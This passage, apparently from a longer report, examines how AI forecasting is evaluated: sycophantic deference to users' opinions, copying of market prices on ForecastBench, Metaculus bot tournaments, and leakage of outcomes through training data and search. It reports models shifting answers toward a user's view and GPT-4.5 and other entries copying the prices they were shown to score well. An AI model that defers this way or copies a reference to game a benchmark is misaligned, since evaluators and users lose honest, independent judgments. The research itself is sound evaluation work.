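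A human forecast or a price is evidence, so a model that moves toward it could be reasoning well. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate this use of evidence from deference. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, without mentioning anyone's opinion. They then asked again, adding either that a named person believed the outcome would happen or that the user did. If the two opinions are equally good evidence, any extra movement toward the user's opinion, compared with the named person's, is sycophancy.

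The other tasks concerned moral judgements and cultural norms. Atwell and colleagues report average shifts in log-odds, and the table shows how shifts of that size would change a forecast of 0.60.

| Model | Another person believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.74 |
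| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o mini moved only slightly more when the user held the view than when another person did. The smallest Llama model moved 23 points for the user and hardly at all for the other person. Some of the extra movement for the user may be reasonable, since the researchers picked the other person's name at random from a list of popular first names, and a user who asks about a negotiation might know more about it than a stranger.

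Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own numbers. For example, if a model gives the treaty a 0.60 chance of entering into force and thinks a news item is twice as likely if it will as if it won't, the odds double from 1.5 to 3 and the answer should be 0.75. The user's opinion always favoured the outcome, so it tended to push answers that were already too high further from the Bayesian answer and answers that were too low toward it. GPT-4o mini's typical error rose by 0.097 when its answer was already too high and fell by 0.104 when it was too low. Over all cases the error fell by only 0.012, so a model can defer to its users constantly with almost no effect on its average error.

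### A false consensus

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a statement in favour of a plausible wrong answer, so every switch to that answer lowered accuracy.

The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or several independent sources that agreed, far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more when told it had been right more often in the past. Telling them that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that they were agreeing just to please the user.

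Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely ordinary updating that gives too much weight to what the user says. If so, a low sycophancy score may only mean that the model rarely changes its answers. A further comparison included questions the models had first got wrong, paired with a claim for the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was much better at resisting the user, but it also did not adopt most of the good corrections.

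Prompts that warned against deferring to the user also reduced the influence of credible sources. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. An evaluator who tells a model to disregard other people's opinions may get a model that uses evidence poorly. These were factual questions with fixed answers, so the percentages can't be applied to forecasts about treaties.

### Why a forecaster might herd

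Human forecasters also move toward the consensus, and economists have explained why they might do so deliberately. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analyse forecasters who want clients to think they are well informed.

If the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2%, an economist's private evidence points to 4%, and the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who expect honesty will infer that the private evidence pointed to 4%, and will later judge the economist by how close that figure was to actual growth. Because the economist expects growth of 3%, the economist would prefer clients to infer 3%, which they will if the forecast is 2.5%. Once clients expect this shading, they stop taking forecasts at face value, and in equilibrium the forecasts become vaguer instead of leaning toward the consensus.

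The incentive to defer reverses in a contest where only the winner gets a prize. A forecaster who stays close to everyone else has little chance of winning, so forecasters have a reason to exaggerate any disagreement. A leaderboard that draws attention only to its top entry could have the same effect.

Scoring against a later price creates a reason to herd that doesn't depend on reputation. Suppose an expert knows that a treaty has a 0.90 chance when the market price is 0.70, and expects enough of that knowledge to reach traders by June to move the price a quarter of the way to 0.90. The expected June price is then 0.75, so reporting 0.75 gives the best expected June score. Compared with an honest 0.90, it improves the expected June score by 0.0225 and worsens the expected Brier score against the outcome in December by the same amount. A language model has no career to protect, but its developer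 may pick the version with the best June score or train the model on such scores.

### Testing for deference

The simplest test is to ask the same question in separate sessions, with and without the price. If the price is 0.60 and the model forecasts 0.40 without it and 0.56 with it, the forecast has moved 16 of the 20 points toward the price, which gives w = 0.8. Over many questions, the evaluator can estimate w by regressing the model's shift on the gap between the price and its unaided forecast. The evaluator can also score the unaided forecasts as the model's own judgment.

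Random variation in the unaided forecasts distorts this regression because it affects both the gap and the shift. If true disagreements are about ten points and the random variation is five, a model that ignores the price would appear to give it a weight of 0.2. Averaging several unaided runs reduces this error.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by showing the model, for example, the true price of 0.60 in half the runs and a false price of 0.75 in the rest. If the average forecasts are 0.56 and 0.68, a 15-point difference in price has moved the forecast by 12 points, so w is again 0.8. Random variation in the forecasts makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the evaluator chose the prices.

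A weight of 0.8 on a false price doesn't indicate sycophancy, since the model had no evidence that the price was false. To test for sycophancy, the evaluator has to attribute the same 0.75 to different sources: a busy market, a market with three traders, the user, or a source that has been right half the time. A model that weighs evidence should move its forecast much less for the source that has been right half the time than for the busy market. Shapira and colleagues' test with stated accuracy rates uses this design, with facts instead of forecasts.

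An altered price can also help show whether a model has looked up the real one. Suppose a model answers 0.40 with no price and no search tool. The evaluator then turns search on and shows it a false price of 0.75. If the model now answers 0.60, which is the real price, it has probably found that price by searching.

### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Evaluators can also collect forecasts before there is a crowd forecast to copy. Metaculus has done this since July 2024 in a series of tournaments for forecasting bots, which mostly combine language models with news searches.

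In the first tournament, Metaculus kept each question open to bots for 24 hours and counted only the last forecast. Ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answered some of the same questions in a private project, so neither group could see the other's answers. The organisers favoured questions that other sites had not asked. They also proposed giving a repeated question half the weight, partly because earlier forecasts on it would be available to copy.

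Metaculus compares the Pros' median forecast with that of a team of leading bots. The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference in their logarithmic scores, and it is negative when the Pros did better. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of about 0.57 if the Pros gave it 0.70. The table combines results from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

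| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

In Summer 2026 the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from significant (p = 0.935). The interval in the table is derived from this p-value and includes a moderate lead for either side. Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-parity applies only to the ten best bots.

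The improvement since mid-2025 is too large to be due to chance. Copying the Pros can't explain it either, because in Spring 2026 Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots on all 99 shared questions. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. On the 63 yes/no questions, the bots scored −2.51.

Hiding the Pros' forecasts doesn't hide every consensus. The Spring questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing, which financial analysts and traders also try to predict. Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers and found that bots that checked similar questions or markets tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.34 across 41 bots. But the survey covered 33 features, and the result was not significant after correcting for that many tests. The tournaments are therefore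 good evidence that the leading bots can forecast well without seeing the Pros' forecasts, but not that they can do so without any market prices.

### The Financial Times test

The Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, for which market prices are easy to find. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes the results. The newspaper ran the system on past meetings from November 2024 onward, with controls meant to keep later information out.

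The system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations suggest that this was because it drew on market probabilities. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." A week before the September 2025 meeting, it said its starting points were Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. The Financial Times concluded that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs."

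According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters held at 100% before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 rate cut, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. The advantage over the market on that one decision was small, because a forecast of 0.92 has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis in which the superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures over 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment sells these forecasts, though, and even the longer record rests on few events because the Fed schedules only eight rate decisions a year.

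Good Judgment also argues that a system anchored to market trackers will follow the market when it overreacts. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply toward an end to rate rises, while the superforecasters barely moved and proved right. A system that gave the market a weight of 0.8 would have moved 16 points in response to a 20-point swing. The AI system's quoted explanations don't establish how much weight it gave the market, because a language model's account of its reasoning can differ from what determined its answer. Rerunning the September 2025 forecast with an altered FedWatch figure would measure that weight directly.

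## What ForecastBench's market scores measure

ForecastBench has scored forecasts on open questions against the crowd's forecast, and it shows many models the crowd's forecast before they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the benchmark and collects a new round of forecasts every two weeks. Half of the standard questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices or counts of protests. The rest are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. FRI calls all four sites markets, including those where nobody bets money.

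### One question's path through the benchmark

In the original procedure described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a program updates a bank of questions every night, choosing market questions with a lot of trading. A language model sorts the questions by subject and removes poor ones. The program then draws each round's questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters. Teams with language models receive the questions only on the due date and have 24 hours to answer, to limit their time to game the system.

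The program also saves the market price on the day of the draw, which FRI calls the freeze value. Only some models see this price in their prompts. If the treaty contract had been part of a round due on 2 March, those models would have seen the 20 February price, which is 0.56 in the table.

| Date | What happens | Price or outcome | Score of the 0.70 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | The program draws the question and saves the price | 0.56 | |
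| 2 March | Models receive the question and submit forecasts | 0.60 | |
| 2 June | The nightly score uses the previous day's price | 0.75 | 0.0025 |
| After 31 December | The final score uses the outcome | 1 or 0 | 0.09 or 0.49 |

Under the original rules, an open question's nightly score was the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. Once the site resolved the question, the Brier score replaced this provisional score. Karger and colleagues justified using the crowd forecast by arguing that "crowd forecasts tend toward ground truth as the resolution date approaches."

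That is a good reason to trust the score shortly before resolution, but the nightly scores began long before then. A 2025 round included a question on whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Early scores on a question like that mostly measure how closely the forecast matches a market price the model may already have seen.

Final scores are also much larger than the provisional scores they replace. If the treaty's June price of 0.75 is correct, the forecast's score will rise from 0.0025 to an average of 0.19 at resolution. If the price is sufficient, the expected increase is the same for every model that answered the question. But a model from a recent round, with most of its questions still open, would look better than an equally good model whose questions had resolved.

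*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference slides, gives early results under these rules. With the same style of prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average market score of 0.133 without the freeze value and 0.107 with it. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 in both cases. Seven of the eight model entries in the top ten were given the market prices.

Originally, a team could do even better by leaving a market question blank than by copying the freeze value, because FRI filled in missing answers with the crowd forecast from the due date, which was ten days newer. The researchers admitted that this might seem too generous, but they did not want teams to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the sites themselves.

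### Whether open questions still count

The April 2025 slides still describe scoring unresolved questions against the crowd, but the current tournament leaderboard, which ranks entries on both dataset and market questions, seems to count only resolved questions. The best evidence for this is *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an unreviewed forum post that recomputes the market scores from FRI's published data and code.

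Superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and 57 had resolved by August 2026. Using only those 57, Dominus calculated a market score of 75.58 on the leaderboard's current scale, which closely matches the published score of 75.6. The leaderboard therefore probably leaves out open questions. Dominus also found that missing answers now count as forecasts of 50%, and that a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

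In the current ranking, FRI appears to compare the market price's error with the model's once the outcome is known. It no longer seems to use the price in place of an unknown outcome.

### How FRI adjusts for difficulty

In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to compare models that had answered different questions. For each market question, FRI now subtracts the squared error of the market price from that of the forecast. The code that Dominus examined uses the price on the due date:

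adjusted score = (p − Y)² − (due-date price − Y)².

A negative adjusted score means the forecast was more accurate than the price. With a due-date price of 0.60, the model's 0.70 forecast for the treaty will score −0.07 if the treaty enters into force and +0.13 if it doesn't. The adjusted score is the gain over the earlier price with the sign reversed and the outcome used in place of the later price.

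Dataset questions have no price, so FRI estimates their difficulty with a regression that gives every forecaster and every question its own term. FRI tested the whole method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

In the real data, when the price's squared error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. The adjustment subtracts all of the market's error, so it gives forecasters too much credit on questions that the market got badly wrong. This favors entries that answered more of those questions, though Dominus found that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

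FRI makes new models wait 50 days before they join the tournament leaderboard, because it found that rankings take about that long to become reasonably stable. Even then, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

The wait doesn't remove the bias from questions that resolve early. Suppose an entry gives a probability of 0.45 to each of a hundred events happening within a year, and both the market price and the true probability are 0.30. After 50 days, about four of the events have happened and the other questions are still open. The entry's adjusted score on those four is −0.19, so it seems far better than the market. Once all hundred questions have resolved, its expected score is +0.02, slightly worse than the market.

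Provisional scores for the open questions would have prevented this error. The error's effect on the leaderboard depends on how many market questions have distant deadlines. Questions that can resolve only on a fixed date don't cause the error.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

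(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. An index of 70 doesn't mean 70% of the forecasts were right. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would lean the right way every time but score only 51.

The post originally said that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers pointed out the mistake, and FRI published a correction on 5 March. On a single question, the index is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, as a percentage. That rule rewards exaggeration, as in the die example.

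The incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears when FRI takes the square root of an average over many questions. In Kučinskas and colleagues' example, with only ten independent questions and a true probability of 0.70, the best forecast was very close to 0.70. The leaderboard averages hundreds of questions before taking the square root, so the mistake didn't change the rankings.

The choice of scale can still affect claims about progress. A straight line through Brier scores becomes a curve when the scores are converted to the index. FRI fitted a straight line to each and projected that models would match superforecasters in March 2027 using Brier scores, or in May 2027 using the index.

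The leaderboard converts adjusted scores on market questions into an index. Because adjusted scores can be negative, it first adds a constant C, the average squared error of the due-date price over the pool of resolved market questions. An entry that matches the due-date price has an adjusted score of zero, so its index is (1 − √C) × 100. In August 2026, C was 0.0769, so the due-date price had an index of 72.3.

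C changes as questions resolve, so the same forecasts can have a different index a few months later. In the table, the April scores for the superforecasters and the best AI entry come from Good Judgment, and the formula gives the adjusted scores.

| | Index, April 2026 | Index, August 2026 | Adjusted score, April | Adjusted score, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 | 0 | 0 |
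| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Best AI entry | 75.8 | 76.6 | +0.002 | −0.022 |

The superforecasters' index fell by almost five points, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score was unchanged. The best AI entry's index rose by less than one point, which understates the improvement in its adjusted score. The best AI entry in April was slightly less accurate than the due-date price, while the best in August, a newer submission, was more accurate. Adjusted scores are therefore better for comparing market results from different months.

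### GPT-4.5's copied prices

In the October 2025 results, GPT-4.5 was the best language model on market questions, although the benchmark included newer models by then. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It submitted exactly the price it was shown on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of that price.

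The exact matches and tiny differences are stronger evidence of copying than the correlation. Market prices range from near 0 to near 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. If the shown prices had a standard deviation of 35 points, the model's forecasts could differ from them by about four points on a typical question and still have a correlation of 0.994, and differences of that size could contain useful information.

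FRI concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the freeze value, and pointed out that looking up the current price would be a better shortcut, because it would give them ten more days of news. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. If the newer prices were calibrated and reflected all the information in the older ones, this gap implies that prices typically moved by about nine points in those ten days.

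Copying also hides improvement in the models' own forecasts. On FRI's separate baseline leaderboard, where models had no tools or market prices, the best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year. On the tournament leaderboard, where models had access to the prices, the scores improved by only 0.015 a year. A model that starts close to the price has little room to improve unless it can find the market's errors.

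### A score for copying

Setting the market's own score to zero makes it easy to calculate what a copier would get. Dominus took the index of the due-date price and adjusted it for the freeze value's larger error, which gives

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.93.

As of 11 August 2026, an entry that copied the shown price would have scored 70.93 on market questions, and one that copied the live price on the due date would have scored 72.26. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.93 on these questions.

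FRI had also run its baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the freeze value. The forecasts were better with the price in 29 of 30 runs, and the median gain was 15.66 index points. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still. Seeing the price brought the models' forecasts much closer to it, but the remaining differences lowered their scores on average.

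That experiment shows how the price affects forecasts from simple prompts without access to news. It can't show how much the price helps a system that searches the web, because outside teams don't submit paired forecasts with and without the price. Those teams also don't have to disclose what information their systems have.

Dominus then tested whether individual entries differed significantly from the market. The data covered 423,396 resolved forecasts from 33 rounds, and 527 entries had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each of these entries, Dominus repeatedly resampled its questions to estimate the uncertainty in its adjusted score. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate.

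Adjusted scores use the due-date price, which was not in any prompt. The test therefore shows that most entries did worse than a price they could have looked up on the day they submitted. It doesn't establish the post's claim that those 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown. An entry that copied the freeze value would trail the due-date price by 0.0076 on average and, with enough questions, could be counted among the 442.

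Two entries were significantly more accurate than the due-date price before the correction for multiple tests. They were a system from the forecasting developer Cassi AI, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median, at −0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out.

The argument works fairly well for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which FRI drew attention to because it had done well on the leaderboard. Many of the questions behind that ranking are also in Dominus's test, so the p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence. Cassi's results on later questions would be a better test.

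Several anonymous entries gave forecasts very close to market prices. One was within half a percentage point on 67% of its questions and another on 58%. Dominus warns that this resemblance doesn't show how a forecast was made. Close matches are also easy to get on this benchmark, because half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would be near the price.

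### The dispute over parity

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including ones from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which led the group, searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. It was also the first AI entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

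FRI itself cautioned that it had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped, and FRI considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries.

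A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the uncertainty here is large. Cassi's adjusted score on market questions is 0.005 better than the superforecasters'. Dominus's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each score. Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors may be independent. If they are, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. Both figures are larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market price.

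Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days after FRI's announcement, objecting mainly that FRI was comparing improving AI systems with a human record frozen in July 2024. The difficulty adjustment is meant to address this by comparing each group with the market on the questions that group answered. This works only if market prices were equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026. Cassi's lead over the market would be more impressive than the superforecasters' earlier lead if prices had become more accurate, and less impressive if the newer questions came from less carefully traded markets.

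Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. Its April article said that about eight people had answered each question on average, while even its basic commissions use at least 16. It also cited randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams did better than individuals. These objections are a good reason not to treat the 2024 median as the best that superforecasters can do, but they don't count against the narrower claim that AI systems have matched it.

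The two organisations also disagree about what the market questions test. FRI considers them a better test of human-like judgment than dataset questions, because they often concern new, one-off events. Good Judgment points out that they also include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. A system could answer these largely from sports statistics or climate records. A lead on market questions is therefore weaker evidence of geopolitical judgment than FRI's description suggests.

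Good Judgment's last objection was that FRI's announcement did not mention copying. Copying alone can't explain Cassi's result, since even the live price would have scored only 72.3, compared with Cassi's 76.6. But the system may well start from the market price and improve on it. An earlier Cassi entry was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests an adjustment based on the crowd forecast. If the system does start from the market price, its score measures how well it corrects that price and is much weaker evidence of how it would do on a question with no market.

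The same limitation applies to the superforecasters, who had also seen the freeze values. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score shows that they improved on the market in 2024, but not how well they would have forecast without seeing those values.

Claims based on ForecastBench have become stronger as others repeat them. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on tests such as ForecastBench, leaving out FRI's qualifier "likely". In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's tournaments as evidence that professionals led AI systems by a large margin. The spring results had already made that claim out of date, and Wilson's summer comparison, in which professionals answered new questions, again found no significant lead.

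FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but its results do not seem to be public yet. If people and models answer the same questions on the same day, FRI can compare them without extrapolating across two years of market prices. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same faults as the first unless superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts. Outcomes will also take time, since more than a third of the superforecasters' market questions from the first round still had no final score two years later.

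## What happens when a model is trained on the reference

A model that learned from market prices in training doesn't forecast independently of the market, even if its prompt leaves out the price. Its training text may have included prices, or its developer may have used them as labels or to choose between versions of the model. In tests on past questions, search results can also reveal a later price or the outcome.

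### Outcomes and prices in the training text

Suppose that a year later an evaluator tests a newer model on the treaty and asks it to answer as if it were still 2 March. The model's training text may include the June price, the outcome or both. The table assumes that the treaty entered into force.

| What the model remembers | Forecast | Squared distance from the June price | Gain over the March price | Brier score |
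|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| The June price | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| The outcome | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.04 | 0 |

The model that remembers the outcome has the worst provisional score and a perfect final score. A model that remembers later prices would appear to predict the market very well, with a regression slope of 1. An evaluator who tests models on past questions should therefore compute both scores.

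Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how much remembered outcomes distort a comparison. Fifteen models without search tools gave probabilities for 254 Manifold questions. Many of the 208 questions in the main set had resolved before the newer models' training data ended. A clean set of 94 questions, some of which were also in the main set, had resolved after every model's stated cutoff. The table gives the Brier score of the average forecast in each group of models.

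| Group | Main set | Clean set |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models from commercial providers | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models run locally | 0.345 | 0.340 |

The small models' score was 35.8% worse than the commercial models' on the main set, but only 8.9% worse on the clean set. The clean questions were not harder for the small models, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the commercial models did worse on them. Claude Opus 4.6 also fell from second to ninth in the ranking, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth, although 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably.

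Both groups would have scored better on the clean set by answering 50% every time. Models without search can still forecast later events with some skill. On a different set of questions, Li and colleagues found that four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on events after their training data ended, 0.024 to 0.033 better than the base rate.

Douven also compared each model with the Manifold price at the model's training cutoff, and the market was more accurate every time. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff was September 2024, the Brier scores were 0.347 for the model and 0.204 for the market. The comparison is harder to interpret for models with later cutoffs. By Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff, 156 of the 208 questions had resolved, so the last price before the cutoff was usually the closing price. On those questions, the comparison is between traders who had followed the news almost to the end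 and a model that may have been trained on the result.

Stated cutoffs aren't entirely reliable either. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. In October the press had reported plans for a meeting, so the model may have guessed the date. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

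### Search results that reveal the answer

A model that can search the web may find the answer to a past question even if its training data ended before the answer was known. Researchers usually try to prevent this by limiting searches to pages dated before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of two search engines on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting around 100 pages for each.

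| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a strong clue from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| Directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question, opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article next to a link to news of a December 2023 launch. The absence of an event can also reveal the answer, as when the question is whether a war between the United States and Iran would start by 2024 and a timeline of their conflict runs to 2025 without mentioning one.

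The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions, giving it different groups of pages. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues. They had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect on a benchmark would be smaller. The same model also judged which pages leaked later information, although its judgments mostly agreed with human reviewers' on a sample.

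Removing such pages still leaves some clues, because today's search engine ranks the old pages that remain. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In one dataset generated from news reports, simple classifiers got more than 80% of yes/no questions right. One question, which nobody would think to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

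### What a price label teaches

Developers can also train a model on prices deliberately. Let x be everything the model reads before forecasting, such as the question and some news articles. Training with squared error adjusts the model to reduce the average of (p − label)². If the label is the later price, the best forecast for a given x is E[q1 | x], the average later price of questions that look like this one. If the label is the outcome, the best forecast is E[Y | x]. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the two kinds of training therefore produce forecasts that differ by

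E[q1 | x] − E[Y | x] = E[q1 − Y | x],

which is the price's average error on such questions.

Suppose contracts on unlikely events trade at 5 cents but pay out only 3% of the time. The price is then two percentage points too high, which is an example of the favourite-longshot bias.

| Training label | Forecast the model learns | Squared distance from the price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later price | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0295 |
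| Outcome | 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.0291 |

The model trained on prices gets a perfect provisional score, and its provisional reliability diagram shows no error. The model trained on outcomes is correct but seems two percentage points too low. The model trained on prices overestimates the risk by two thirds, although this barely affects its Brier score.

The model learns only the price errors that it can predict from its input x. If careless trading scatters the prices for similar treaty questions around 0.70, and nothing in the news shows which prices are too high, a model trained on them will forecast 0.70 for every question. Its forecasts could be more accurate than the prices it learned from. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model trained only on market prices will have difficulty surpassing the market.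 This is true when the errors are biases that traders share across similar questions, because the model learns those biases too, but training can average out random errors.

An early system used prices to filter training examples. Lee and colleagues describe how Halawi, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Halawi's team accepted a model's forecast as correct if it lay within 15 percentage points of the crowd forecast, on the side of the actual outcome. If the crowd forecast was 60%, they accepted forecasts from 60% to 75% when the event happened. By the same rule, the range would be 45% to 60% when it didn't.

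This filter uses real outcomes but keeps the model's forecasts close to the crowd's. Suppose events that the crowd puts at 60% actually happen 80% of the time, and the accepted forecasts are spread evenly over each range. The accepted forecasts then average 67.5% for events that happen and 52.5% for events that don't, or 64.5% overall. The model therefore learns 4.5 points of the 20-point correction it needs, which is less than a quarter.

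### When prices are the better labels

An outcome of 1 or 0 is a very noisy estimate of a probability of 0.70, whereas a market price might be within ten points of it. Suppose a model learns by averaging the labels of n similar questions. The outcomes are right on average but have a variance of 0.21. The prices are two points too high on average and have random errors with a standard deviation of ten points. The learned forecast then has the following typical error.

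| Similar questions in training | Trained on outcomes | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |

Prices are better training labels than outcomes for up to about 500 similar questions, after which outcomes are better. If the price bias were five points, outcomes would be better after only 80. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. In some of their cases, the best label was a price taken after the forecast but before the outcome, because it reflected some of the news since the forecast and was less noisy than a final yes or no.

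Price labels are also available sooner. The treaty's June price can serve as a label six months before its outcome. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that a single outcome reveals little about which of a model's searches or reasoning steps helped, while a series of prices provides many intermediate targets. They describe choosing prices over outcomes as trading variance for bias.

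A model trained on outcome labels can also memorise the answers if it sees the same questions many times, and its forecasts can then drift toward 0% and 100%. A model trained on market prices that memorises a price of 0.70 at least learns a plausible probability.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Amit Levy used school mathematics problems to test how noisy labels affect training. He chose problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. A small model trained on the answers got about 75% right. When Levy replaced each answer with a random yes or no drawn at that probability, the model got about 65% right, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for using the correct format. The experiment shows how much noise can slow learning, but its non-random labels were exact, unlike market prices.

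Levy then trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the prices of 512 busy Polymarket contracts. The smallest model's cross-entropy from the market price fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Levy reports in a note dated October 2026 that only eight of 1,024 news summaries gave the price or a figure close to it, which is too few for leaked prices to explain these scores. But in the thesis, Levy scored the models only against Polymarket prices, so the scores don't show whether the models also became better at forecasting events.

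### Training on outcomes

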